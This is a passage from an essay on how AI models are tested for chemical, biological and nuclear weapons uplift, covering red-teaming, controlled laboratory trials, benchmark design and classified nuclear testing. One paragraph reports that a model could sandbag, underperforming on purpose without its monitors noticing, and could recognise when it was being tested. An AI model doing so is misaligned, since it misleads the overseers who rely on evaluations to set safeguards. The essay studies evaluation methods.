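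Versions with the full public safeguards had refused all the requests throughout, so not every user could have exploited the flaw. But OpenAI can switch the filters off for trusted customers, and attackers may find ways past them, which leaves the model's own refusals as the next line of defence. An outsider without special access could not have found the flaw, because the filters would have blocked the requests. This supports private access more than expert grading, since a program could have counted the refusals. The swapped sequences did require expertise, because someone had to decide whether an apparently harmless answer was really harmless.

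### From RAND's teams to Anthropic's biologists

In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, published an early study in which 15 small teams planned biological attacks, some using only the internet and others also using a chatbot. Expert graders found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. Gupta and colleagues give the p-value as 0.64, which means that if the chatbots had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. The result was reassuring, but with so few teams, only a large effect would have stood out.

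The study is now mainly of historical interest because it tested the models of summer 2023, in public versions that sometimes refused to help. Access to one chatbot slightly lowered the teams' scores and access to another slightly raised them, which is about what one would expect if neither made much difference. The result was fair evidence about those products, but not about a 2026 model without safeguards.

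Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the company combined expert red-teaming with two planning exercises, one on virology procedures and one on catastrophic biological scenarios. It tested 33 PhD-level biologists. Those with the model averaged 0.64 out of 1, and those with only the internet averaged 0.37, a statistically significant difference. However, the graders did not consider even the best plans fully viable.

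These findings are compatible because a five-stage plan can average 77% and still almost certainly fail if one stage is wrong. The biologists with the model earned about 70% more marks, which is good evidence that the model helped trained scientists but weaker evidence about how close any of them came to a weapon. To judge that, a reader would want to know which stages failed and how easily a specialist could have fixed them, but these are the details Anthropic has most reason to keep private.

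Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. It treats Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and said that without its safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. These statements suggest that Anthropic was not confident in its tests.

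Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, appeared on September 1 and left the judgement on new weapons largely unchanged. Anthropic found the new model faster and broader in its abilities, but saw no new kind of ability and no fix for the main weaknesses of Mythos 5. Models keep saturating the formal tests for CB-2, so Anthropic increasingly bases this judgement on red-teaming, uplift trials and tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a scenario.

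This shift is probably unavoidable, but it makes changes over time harder to interpret. Anyone can see that a score has risen from 50% to 60%, but if this year's panel is more worried than last year's, it is much harder to tell whether the model improved or the panel had different members.

Governments run closed tests as well. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that leading models had overtaken PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. It also found that models with tools such as web search could increasingly automate parts of dual-use work, including the design of workable procedures. The institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. OpenAI treated the reasoning version as High capability in biology and chemistry. Government testers do not depend on developers for income and can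 employ people with security clearances, which matters most for nuclear weapons. They still depend on developers for early access, especially to versions without safeguards.

### Few experts, few routes

The most obvious objection to OpenAI's pilot is that its two experts could not think of everything. Suppose that a model would give dangerous help in response to one line of questioning, and that each expert has a 30% chance of thinking of it. Two experts working independently would both miss it 49% of the time, and ten would all miss it about 3% of the time. In practice, adding people helps less than this, because experts trained in the same field tend to have the same ideas and overlook the same things.

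Defenders of red-teaming can answer that even a small test can show that a model is able to give a dangerous answer, because it takes only one expert to get the answer and confirm that it would work. Gupta and colleagues accept this and value red-teaming as a way to discover failures and prove that a dangerous ability exists. They add that red-teaming without a control group gives no stable estimate of how much a model helps people in general.

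The reply works only when the experts find something. A company that wants to rule out a capability has to rely on its experts finding nothing, which is the weakest evidence a small panel can provide. Zhang quotes Anthropic's warning that clearly ruling out its next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible" with current methods.

OpenAI has partly met Li and colleagues' complaint about narrow private exercises. It considers several kinds of attacker, and the pandemic experts' open-ended prompts were meant to go beyond the routes that testers had chosen in advance. But testers can cover only some routes in an 18-day assessment, and SecureBio could cover even fewer in the four days before its first findings, while an attacker might have months. A sensible compromise is for the experts to focus on the bottlenecks, because an attacker who takes an unusual route will often still have to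 get past one of them.

The verdict also depends on who gives it. A virologist who spent years learning to keep cultures alive may doubt that written advice could replace that experience, while a colleague who has watched students learn quickly may be more alarmed by the same transcript. Blind grading prevents graders from favouring the plans they expect to be better, and a scoring guide makes them apply the same criteria. It also helps to have separate panels of technical and operational experts estimate a plan's chance of success, because a large gap between their estimates suggests that the verdict depends on the choice of panel. None of these methods would expose a mistake that all the experts share. Outsiders would also struggle to catch one when the developer picks the experts and publishes only a sentence or two of their report.

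A newer worry is that the model may perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do this without its monitors noticing. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and Mowshowitz worries that this may have distorted its biological results. If so, the pandemic experts may have judged the model weak because it withheld some of its ability.

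There is no direct evidence that this happened. OpenAI's finding comes from tests in which it pushed the model to evade its monitors, and a model that can hide an ability on request may never do so unprompted. Persistent questioning might also expose a model that is pretending, for example if it fails an easy question after answering a harder one on the same subject. The pilot's short, open-ended prompts were not well suited to catching that. Mowshowitz doubts that GPT-6.2 Astra belongs at the Critical level in biology, but is not confident that it falls short.

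## The case for controlled trials with human participants

The two pandemic experts who questioned GPT-6.2 Astra could judge its answers, but not what a person would achieve by following them. Supporters of uplift trials say most other tests have the same gap. Benchmarks don't involve users, and red teams usually have no control group, so neither measures how much further someone gets with a model than with a search engine.

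Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue for controlled trials in detail in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. They accept that many safety tests already involve people, but most of these people only rate a model's answers. Red-teamers use the model more as an attacker would, but their exercises tend to stop once the model produces something harmful, before anyone tries to act on it.

### The missing baseline

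In a 2023 classroom exercise, three small groups of students without scientific training asked chatbots to help them plan a biological attack. The researchers who ran it concluded that such models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) object that nobody checked what the students could have found online without a chatbot.

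Researchers found much smaller effects when they added a control group. RAND tested 15 teams and found no significant difference between those with access to a model and those without. OpenAI ran a larger trial in which 100 people, half of them biologists with PhDs and half students, attempted research tasks related to biological threats. Vaccaro and colleagues put the improvement from GPT-4 at about 15%, which was not statistically significant.

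Peppin and colleagues concluded that the language models of 2024 posed no immediate biological risk. They were assessing GPT-4 and its contemporaries, so their conclusion can't be used to judge current models. In 2026, biologists who planned with Claude Mythos Preview did significantly better than those without it. The objection about method is still valid, however, and also applies to OpenAI's pandemic experts, who had no comparison group either.

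Peppin and colleagues also object that getting information is only an early stage in making a weapon. An attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and a study of planning does not measure any of these. This objection applies to written trials as well as benchmarks, and it is the main reason to move trials into a laboratory.

### What a sound trial requires

Vaccaro and colleagues want every trial to compare three conditions: people with ordinary tools, the model alone, and people with the model. The model-alone condition shows whether participants contributed anything or only passed on the model's work. It suits written tasks better than laboratory ones, because a model cannot do physical lab work without a robot.

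Uplift can be measured as a ratio, U, which is the performance of people with the model divided by that of people without it. A U of 1 means the model made no difference. If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it, U is infinite, which can be read as a warning that the model has given people an ability they lacked. A small trial could easily produce that warning by chance. If 5% of people can do a task unaided, a control group of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none of them.

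In safety testing, missing a real effect could be far worse than reporting a false one, which is the error that most behavioural researchers chiefly worry about. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore ask for enough participants to give a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, such as a fivefold uplift. They also reject "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. Anyone who claims that a model is safe should have to show that its uplift is below a limit chosen in advance.

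Few published studies come close to this standard. Of the nine evaluations in their review, four did not report how many people took part, and only OpenAI shared its data.

A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States shows how little a small trial can settle. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make common laboratory bacteria produce a protein related to insulin. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with o1 finished, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four with o1 and three without it had finished, and a chemical test confirmed the protein for three with o1 and two without it.

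Three people in the o1 group finished on their first attempt, compared with one in the control group, but this difference could be due to chance. If o1 had made no difference and the same four people would have finished anyway, random assignment would have put at least three of them in the o1 group about 26% of the time. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups.

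The staff's observations during the pilot were more useful. An earlier version of ChatGPT, which could watch and talk to volunteers, kept telling them to press a red button on machines that had no red button. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that trials should concentrate on recording how a model helps or misleads people rather than on statistical significance. That makes sense for designing safeguards, but a company deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold still needs some estimate of how large the uplift is.

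### Active Site's laboratory trial

Active Site's trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), was large enough to attempt such an estimate. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

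An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. Everyone first took the same four-hour course on using language models. The organisers then blocked AI tools for the internet-only group, including the AI summaries in search results.

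Participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure a quantity of RNA. The organisers used unrelated materials across the tasks so that nobody could combine the results into anything dangerous. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

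The researchers' main question, registered in advance, was how many participants would complete the core sequence of cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production.

| Share who succeeded | With models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 81.8% | 77.6% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| DNA assembly | 15.6% | 18.4% |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% |
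| RNA measurement | 10.4% | 6.6% |
| **Core sequence of three tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

In the bottom row, four people with models succeeded, as did five without. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with the models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half.

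The researchers had expected much higher completion rates. They planned for 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, and outside forecasters predicted 27% and 12%. At the rate the control group achieved, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard formula, a trial would need roughly 440 people per group to have a 95% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

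Cell culture gave the clearest sign of a benefit. The difference among all participants just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), but people with models succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without, a significant difference. This result deserves some caution because the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.

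Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. If 10% of novices can do a task unaided, this estimate implies that about 14% could do it with AI, and plausibly anywhere from 7% to 26%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it is weaker evidence than a result from an analysis they had committed to in advance.

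The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. People with models were more likely to reach every step except the final step of DNA assembly. These results overlap, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so a single early lead can appear in several of them. The researchers' analysis of progress within each task put the probability of a benefit between 81% and 96%, which supports the view that models help but leaves room for doubt.

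Records of what participants did help explain why people with models got further but didn't finish more often. In DNA assembly, the models frequently gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but were no quicker to request the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. That fits with tacit knowledge being a bottleneck, since a video can show what healthy cells look like more easily than a paragraph can.

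Hong and colleagues' results are good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices many times more successful in a laboratory. They would count against the fivefold uplift that Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example, but they provide little evidence for or against a doubling.

How much a given uplift would matter is a separate question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a companion study, reports that forecasters associated a future finding of fivefold uplift with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimates of biological risk also moved closer together after they learned the trial's results. This suggests trials can reduce disagreement, although the forecasters had also seen one another's estimates, which may have had the same effect.

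### Amazon's trial of attack planning

The study by Amazon and Nemesys Insights covered all four CBRN fields and far more people, but its participants wrote plans and did no laboratory work. Gupta and colleagues report 527 participants, though their group sizes add up to 531. They call their method a threshold exceedance framework because it defines in advance what would count as crossing a threshold.

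Gupta and colleagues first set criteria for who may take part. For biology, a participant needed at least one college-level course in a relevant subject but could not have completed a degree in one. They reasoned that people with less training could not act on a model's advice and that people with more might not need any. The nuclear trial had no minimum, since ordinary nuclear physics courses teach little about weapons. Their other criteria set out which stages a plan must cover and how much better it must be.

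Participants fell into three groups of nearly equal size:

- The first group planned for a day with an ordinary search engine, then revised their plans with the model in a second session.
- The second group planned with the search engine and did not return.
- The third group used the model from the start and did not return.

This design separately measures how much the model helps people create a plan, by comparing the third group's plans with everyone else's first-day plans, and how much it helps them improve one, by comparing the first group's two versions.

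Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if both comparisons showed a statistically significant gain on the same measure, and each gain was at least 10% of the measure's scale. A pre-release model met this standard only in the radiological field. In chemistry, its help with revising the operational parts of plans came close.

Experts rated the model's instruction at expert level or better in 69% of cases in chemistry, 68% in the radiological field, 26% in the nuclear field and 19% in biology, all above the study's limit of 10%. A red team that looked only at the quality of the model's help might therefore have raised concerns in all four fields, while the comparison with control groups gave reason for concern in only one. This is probably the best evidence so far that the missing baseline matters in practice.

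However, the standard for material uplift was strict and may have missed smaller effects. Gupta and colleagues used a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the p-value required when researchers make many comparisons. With 20 measures, each would need a p-value below 0.0025 instead of 0.05. Vaccaro and colleagues warn against relying on such corrections in safety research because they can conceal real risks. Requiring two significant results makes effects even harder to detect. If each comparison had a 60% chance of detecting a real effect and the two were independent, both would detect it only 36% of the time.

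The design could also overstate the model's effect. No group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement in the second session may have come from the four extra hours of work.

A separate criterion was whether the plans were likely enough to succeed, judged against the record of past plots. The required chance of delivering a weapon was 55% for chemical plans but 7% for radiological ones, because 3 of 42 known radiological plots had led to any use. The experts' average estimate for radiological plans was 23%, well above the threshold. This criterion has no control group, so it cannot show that the model made the plans more likely to succeed.

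Nobody carried out the plans, so the estimates of success are expert opinion. Gupta and colleagues regard this as unavoidable. As in red-teaming, a mistake shared by all the graders could go unnoticed.

In response to the result, Amazon trained the model to resist the kinds of request that had produced the radiological uplift and updated its content filters. In a repeat test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is good evidence about the protected product but weaker evidence about the underlying capability, which the model may have kept. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security, notes that evaluations can support conclusions about capability, safeguards or uplift, depending on their design, but that none measures biological risk directly.

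### Poor users, changing models and missing experts

Some participants in Active Site's trial barely used the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, even though a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failing culture. A determined attacker might use the models more and benefit more. Hong and colleagues found that heavier users were not significantly more successful at cell culture, which is some evidence against this. But participants chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit.

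The trial's conditions were unrealistic in ways that could have raised or lowered the result. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy or set up anything, but they had only eight weeks and could not study in the evenings or ask a friend for help. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, an essay by one of the people involved, says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

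Models also change faster than researchers can test them. Active Site's trial ended on August 22, and its participants gained access to GPT-5 on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18. The result therefore reflects a mixture of models, most of them older. By the time Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026, developers had replaced the main models.

Anthropic's own trials suggest that this matters. Vaccaro and colleagues list its uplift ratios on a virus reconstruction task as 1.32 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.82 with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 with Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic did not report how many people took part, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the direction is plausible. A finding of no uplift therefore goes out of date quickly, while a finding of substantial uplift should last longer because newer models seldom lose abilities.

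The largest gap in the trial evidence concerns expert users. As of early 2026, the published laboratory trials had concentrated on novices, and GovAI called for researchers to start piloting trial designs for experts. Novices are the right participants for testing OpenAI's High level in biology, but trials with them can reveal almost nothing about how much a model would help the experts covered by the Critical level. Anthropic's 33 biologists are closer to those experts, but they were planning on paper.

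Trials with experts will be harder to design. Experts can already complete many routine tasks, so measuring completion would leave little room for improvement. Researchers could instead measure speed or quality, or set a problem that experts usually fail to solve. Setting such a problem is the most relevant option for new threats, but a safe version may not resemble a dangerous one.

### SecureBio's hierarchy of evidence

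Because of these difficulties, cheaper tests are still useful, even if a good trial would be more convincing. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks evidence in four tiers, from lowest to highest: theoretical arguments, what it calls evals, real-world uplift trials, and actual attacks or near misses. The second tier includes benchmarks, simulated research tasks and manual questioning by experts, because they all measure a model's ability without asking anyone to do laboratory work.

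SecureBio compares evals to laboratory tests of a new drug, which are more informative than reasoning about how the drug should work and much cheaper than a clinical trial. Researchers can run evals on every new model, whereas they might manage a large uplift trial once a year. SecureBio also values evals for ruling out risks. It builds several of these tests and so has an interest in this argument, but it concedes that the link between eval scores and potential harm is poorly understood.

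The ranking works better for types of evidence than for individual studies. The Los Alamos pilot belongs to the third tier, but results from ten people should not outweigh a careful set of expert-written tests. SecureBio itself considers very small trials hardly better than anecdotes. It adds that even a large trial can mislead if people read its result as "no risk" when the design could not have detected the risk.

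Anthropic's decision to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows why a developer may have to act on the second tier. Active Site's trial, which included that model, appeared nine months later and could not rule out a doubling of novices' success. If Anthropic had waited for the trial, the model would have lacked those safeguards for most of a year, and Anthropic would still have had to decide under uncertainty. GovAI therefore advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial finds an urgent need for them.

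## What a test loses when sensitive details are left out

Because trials are slow, developers base most decisions about safeguards on tests in which a model answers questions. Critics say open benchmarks leave out the details that matter most. How much accuracy a benchmark loses depends on which details it omits and whether secret questions would test them any better.

### Why testers keep some questions secret

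In biology, test writers leave out sensitive details mainly because of the information hazard. Nobody can withdraw an answer once it is public, and an answer key may help an attacker more than the scattered papers behind it, because it confirms which of several plausible methods works. The wrong options can also help by showing which mistakes to avoid. For WMDP, Li and colleagues decided that they could not publicly list every area of dual-use biology, let alone write questions on all of them. Their questions on the release of pandemic agents cover only historical cases, so WMDP is probably a weaker test of that stage than of the earlier ones.

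Besides the rules on military technology, WMDP's lawyers had to consider the Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian goods and technology with military uses. Such rules can apply to technical information as well as goods, and a question on a public website can be read in any country. Because export controls are legal rules rather than expert judgements about harm, they could restrict a question that a biologist thought harmless and allow one that was hazardous.

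In the nuclear field, the obstacle is classification. US law treats information about designing nuclear weapons and producing the material for them as secret by default, whoever writes it down, and calls it Restricted Data. Without security clearances, a company's staff cannot lawfully read or write the most relevant questions.

These reasons have different consequences for closed testing. When the problem is an information hazard, the developer can choose a few virologists it trusts, let them ask whatever they like and lock up the transcripts. When the problem is classification, the developer is itself one of the outsiders. (Undisclosed software flaws are different again, because the need for secrecy mostly ends once the software's maker has fixed them.)

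### Nuclear testing with the US government

OpenAI's tests of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 illustrate how much a company can test without classified information. Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at MIT, wrote two sets of multiple-choice questions. One had 222 questions on nuclear engineering, mostly on topics relevant to preventing the spread of weapons. The other had 87 harder questions that required expert or tacit knowledge. The highest-scoring OpenAI system, a research agent called deep research, correctly answered 77% of the first set and 74% of the second.

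Scores from tests that leave out sensitive details are hard to interpret. OpenAI concluded in its *GPT-4.5 System Card* that GPT-4.5 could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon, but acknowledged that it could not assess certain steps without classified information. It thought a comprehensive evaluation would require the Department of Energy. OpenAI also noted that fissile material and the facilities for producing it are tightly controlled, expensive and difficult to conceal. The argument about materials and facilities is stronger because it does not depend on what the model knows. But it is more convincing for a lone attacker than for a state, and it applies less to radiological weapons, which do not need fissile material.

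Since early 2024, Anthropic has tested its models for nuclear risks with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the US nuclear stockpile. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic said that it runs no nuclear or radiological tests of its own and does not publish NNSA's results. NNSA gives the company only high-level metrics and guidance.

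A memorandum from President Biden called on the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). In August 2026, the National Security Agency had a key role in a new voluntary testing programme, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

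Classified testing lets people who know how a weapon works ask a model about the steps that matter, which no set of unclassified questions can cover. But it also separates these people from those who understand the model. If NNSA's testers used poor prompts and got poor answers, Anthropic's engineers would have trouble noticing from high-level metrics. Greater secrecy could therefore make elicitation worse and cancel some of the accuracy gained from better questions. Outsiders can't tell how large either effect is.

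Some benefits of classified work can still be shared. NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level it could share with Anthropic, which used the list to build a classifier, a program that flags worrying conversations about nuclear technology. NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so they tested the classifier on hundreds of invented prompts. It caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. In real use it did flag harmless conversations, for example when events in the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons. The invented prompts were a useful substitute for real conversations, but they were easier to classify correctly.

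### False alarms and false reassurance

Leaving sensitive details out of a test can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. Suppose a pottery known for its red copper glaze wants to find out whether an AI model could help a rival copy the glaze. The firing method is a trade secret, so the pottery's test has twenty questions about clay, kilns and ordinary glazes.

In one case, the model answers eighteen questions correctly and the potters are alarmed. But when a rival follows the model's advice on firing, too much air gets into the kiln and the copper turns green instead of red. The alarm is false because the model can supply nearly everything except the step the potters left out of the test.

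In another case, the model answers only five of the proxy questions correctly, and the pottery is falsely reassured. Its tester had allowed only one-word answers and no reference books. A rival lets the same model reason at length and gives it a ceramics handbook and photographs of failed pots. After several attempts, the model works out how to fire the glaze. Secrecy did not cause the poor elicitation, and a secret question with the same one-word limit might have failed too. But the proxy questions were the pottery's only evidence. An expert who had asked about the red glaze itself, and kept asking, might have discovered the mistake.

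GPT-4.5's biology results show signs of both problems. Without its safeguards, the model answered 83% of WMDP's biology questions correctly. OpenAI also gave it private long-answer questions covering sensitive information about five stages of creating a biological threat. Still without safeguards, it scored from 0% to 59%, depending on the stage. Anyone who had seen only the WMDP score would have overestimated what the model could do. With its safeguards on, the model refused to answer and scored 0% on all five stages, which could have led people to underestimate it.

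Experts who red-teamed Claude Mythos 5.1, a much newer model, found similar problems, including calculations that were wrong by a factor of ten or more and guessed figures stated with confidence. According to Anthropic, users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch these errors, while others carried them into their plans. Proxy questions could easily miss such mistakes. Refusals also remained a problem, because even a version without safeguards occasionally refused or underperformed.

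A model can also score low on proxy questions because it does not remember the facts, yet use them well when someone supplies them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained small models on text from which they had removed most material on dual-use biology. The models answered biology questions poorly from memory, but well when given a passage containing the answer. The researchers point out that the danger is limited, because a person who can find the passage can read it without a model. That is reasonable, although a novice might need the model to explain the passage.

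When leading models are tested with proxy questions, false alarms are now the more likely error, because these models seldom score low. For example, SecureBio's "creative biology" questions ask about engineering harmless organisms. Biologists with PhDs scored 14% on a subset of them, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52% on the test. Anthropic does not know what score should cause concern, and treats the test as a weak proxy for the ability to develop new weapons.

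False reassurance is usually the more expensive mistake, because a developer can remove unnecessary safeguards later but cannot reverse an attack.

### How much of the loss comes from multiple choice

GPT-4.5 scored 83% on the multiple-choice questions and much lower on the private ones. The private questions were more sensitive, but they also required long written answers, which are harder to produce than a choice among four options. The gap therefore can't show how much accuracy a test gains from secrecy unless the effect of the format is removed first.

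O'Brien and colleagues wanted to know whether their filtering had removed biological knowledge. A model that was good at guessing could score well without that knowledge, so they gave three models the four options from each of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, but not the questions themselves. The models scored 55%, 51% and 50%, about twice the 25% expected from random guessing. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%.

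All three models chose correctly on 405 questions, or 32% of the set. If each had guessed blindly and independently, all three would have been right on about 1.6% (0.25³), or 20 questions. Even at the models' actual scores, independent guesses would have all been right on only about 14%, or 179 questions. The models tended to succeed on the same questions, which suggests that something in the options gave the answers away. Exposure to the answers in training is an unlikely explanation, because the training data of the best guesser, Llama 3.3, reportedly ended before WMDP's release.

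O'Brien and colleagues dropped the 405 questions and kept the other 868. The table gives the scores of two of their own models, which did see the questions.

| Correct answers (%) | All 1,273 questions | The 405 guessable questions | The remaining 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on unfiltered text | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Model trained on strongly filtered text | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |

Dropping the guessable questions cut the first model's score by almost ten percentage points. Since random guessing would score 25%, that drop is about a third of the model's apparent knowledge.

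However, the 405 questions may still be useful. If they measured only skill at taking tests, removing biology from the training data should have made little difference to the score on them. Instead, the score fell by 24 points, compared with about 9 on the remaining questions. One possible reason is that a model that knows enough biology can often recognise the only true statement among the four options without seeing the question. Another is that the model had learned from the removed text what a correct answer in biology tends to sound like. So although models can answer 32% of the questions from the options alone, the share that tests nothing may be smaller.

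Other evidence suggests the question format matters a great deal. OpenAI took 108 multiple-choice questions from ProtocolQA, the part of LAB-Bench about faulty laboratory procedures, and asked for short written answers instead. GPT-4.5 scored 18%, while the median expert scored 42%. On SecureBio's multiple-choice questions about virology experiments, the same model scored 56%, above the human average of 40%. The two tests used different questions and different people, so the format may not explain the whole difference. But ProtocolQA is public, and its written version was still hard for the model, so making the test more demanding did not require adding sensitive details.

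Test developers can therefore repair much of this loss in a public test. They can drop guessable questions or ask for written answers. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models without showing them the options together. A program measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately and counted the most probable one as the model's choice. The researchers had to exclude 197 questions that make sense only when the options are visible, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer. On the remaining 1,076, the filtered models did no better than chance.

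### What secret questions would repair

Suppose the pottery hires someone it trusts and adds five questions about how it fires the red glaze. If the model gets them all wrong, the pottery has good reason to doubt that the model's eighteen correct answers are cause for alarm. But the secret questions would not remove the one-word limit or show whether the rival owns a suitable kiln.

| What a public question set can miss | Would secret questions repair it? | What else could help |
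|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the withheld step | Yes, if their authors know the right answer | Open-ended questioning by experts |
| Guessing from the options | No | Written answers, or dropping guessable questions |
| Ability hidden by refusals or weak prompts | No | Versions without safeguards, better tools and more attempts |
| Ability to combine the steps | Only if they ask for a whole plan | Long tasks that experts grade |
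| The user's hands-on skill | No | Laboratory trials |
| The user's access to materials and equipment | No | Evidence on suppliers and legal controls |

Written questions can test tacit knowledge more closely than the table might suggest. OpenAI worked with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, to write questions about such knowledge. Some have answers that people normally learn only from contacts in the field or by tracking down a paper's authors. Others cover problems whose solutions are known only to people who have tried the procedure. GPT-4.5 scored 72%, above the 63% scored by an expert at the 80th percentile but below the experts' consensus score of 80%.

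Written questions can't test fully tacit knowledge, because nobody can put it into words. An experienced potter, for example, judges the air in a kiln partly by watching the flame at a small hole in its wall. If a test asks what the flame should look like, a model may describe it perfectly, but a beginner at the kiln may still not recognise it. Keeping the question secret doesn't solve this, because the test measures only the model and not the user's skill.

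The experts Anthropic surveyed generally considered tacit knowledge important, but some thought people overstate it as a barrier. Anthropic said it was unsure how the uplift measured in its tests translates into the real world, and it has funded longer studies of laboratory skill. If hands-on skill is the main barrier, both public and secret question sets will make a knowledgeable model look more dangerous than it is. The omitted knowledge, and the ability to test for it, matter more if that barrier is weaker than most experts think.

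### What would show that the withheld details matter

A fair test would give the same models sensitive and harmless questions of the same format and similar difficulty, with the same elicitation. Li and colleagues came close to this with the 122 biology questions they had removed from WMDP as too sensitive. They tested two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, on these questions before and after unlearning. Each time, the models scored about as well on the removed questions as on the public ones.

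This is the best direct evidence that a test loses little when sensitive details are left out, but it has limits. With only 122 private questions, the margin of error on the difference between the two scores is about nine percentage points. Reducing it to five would take around 500 questions. Both models were also weak by current standards. Similar averages could hide a few crucial questions on which a stronger model would do unusually well or badly. The private questions were also multiple-choice, and may have been just as easy to guess.

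Leaving out sensitive details would matter if models with the same score on harmless public questions had very different scores on the sensitive ones. For example, two models might each answer 80% of the public questions correctly, while one answers 75% of the sensitive questions correctly and the other 40%. A developer who saw only the public scores would treat the models alike and would probably be wrong about one of them. If such gaps were rare, or always too small to change a decision about safeguards, a developer could rely on the public questions for routine testing.

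Harmless tasks may be enough to test some advanced abilities. Anthropic's threshold for help with new weapons depends on whether a model can replace scarce specialists. To study this, Anthropic had biologists work with experts in using language models to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but Anthropic reports that graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Five teams are too few to settle much, and none worked without the model, but the exercise examined whether a model could replace specialists, and nobody had to plan an attack.

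How much a test loses by omitting sensitive details also depends on where people get stuck. In Active Site's trial, most novices failed at ordinary laboratory work with harmless materials, so secret details were probably not their first obstacle. This suggests that a test of help for novices loses relatively little by omitting them. Experts can already do the ordinary work, so they are more likely to lack the withheld details. Keeping a test secret so that it can include these details should therefore improve accuracy more in tests for OpenAI's Critical level, or for Anthropic's threshold for new weapons, than in tests of help for novices.

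Graders in closed exercises could check this prediction by recording, whenever a plan failed, whether it lacked something a public benchmark would have to leave out. A developer could then publish the number of these failures and keep the plans private. NNSA could do the same for its nuclear tests if it judged that the number would reveal nothing sensitive.

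## Whether open scores predict the results of closed tests

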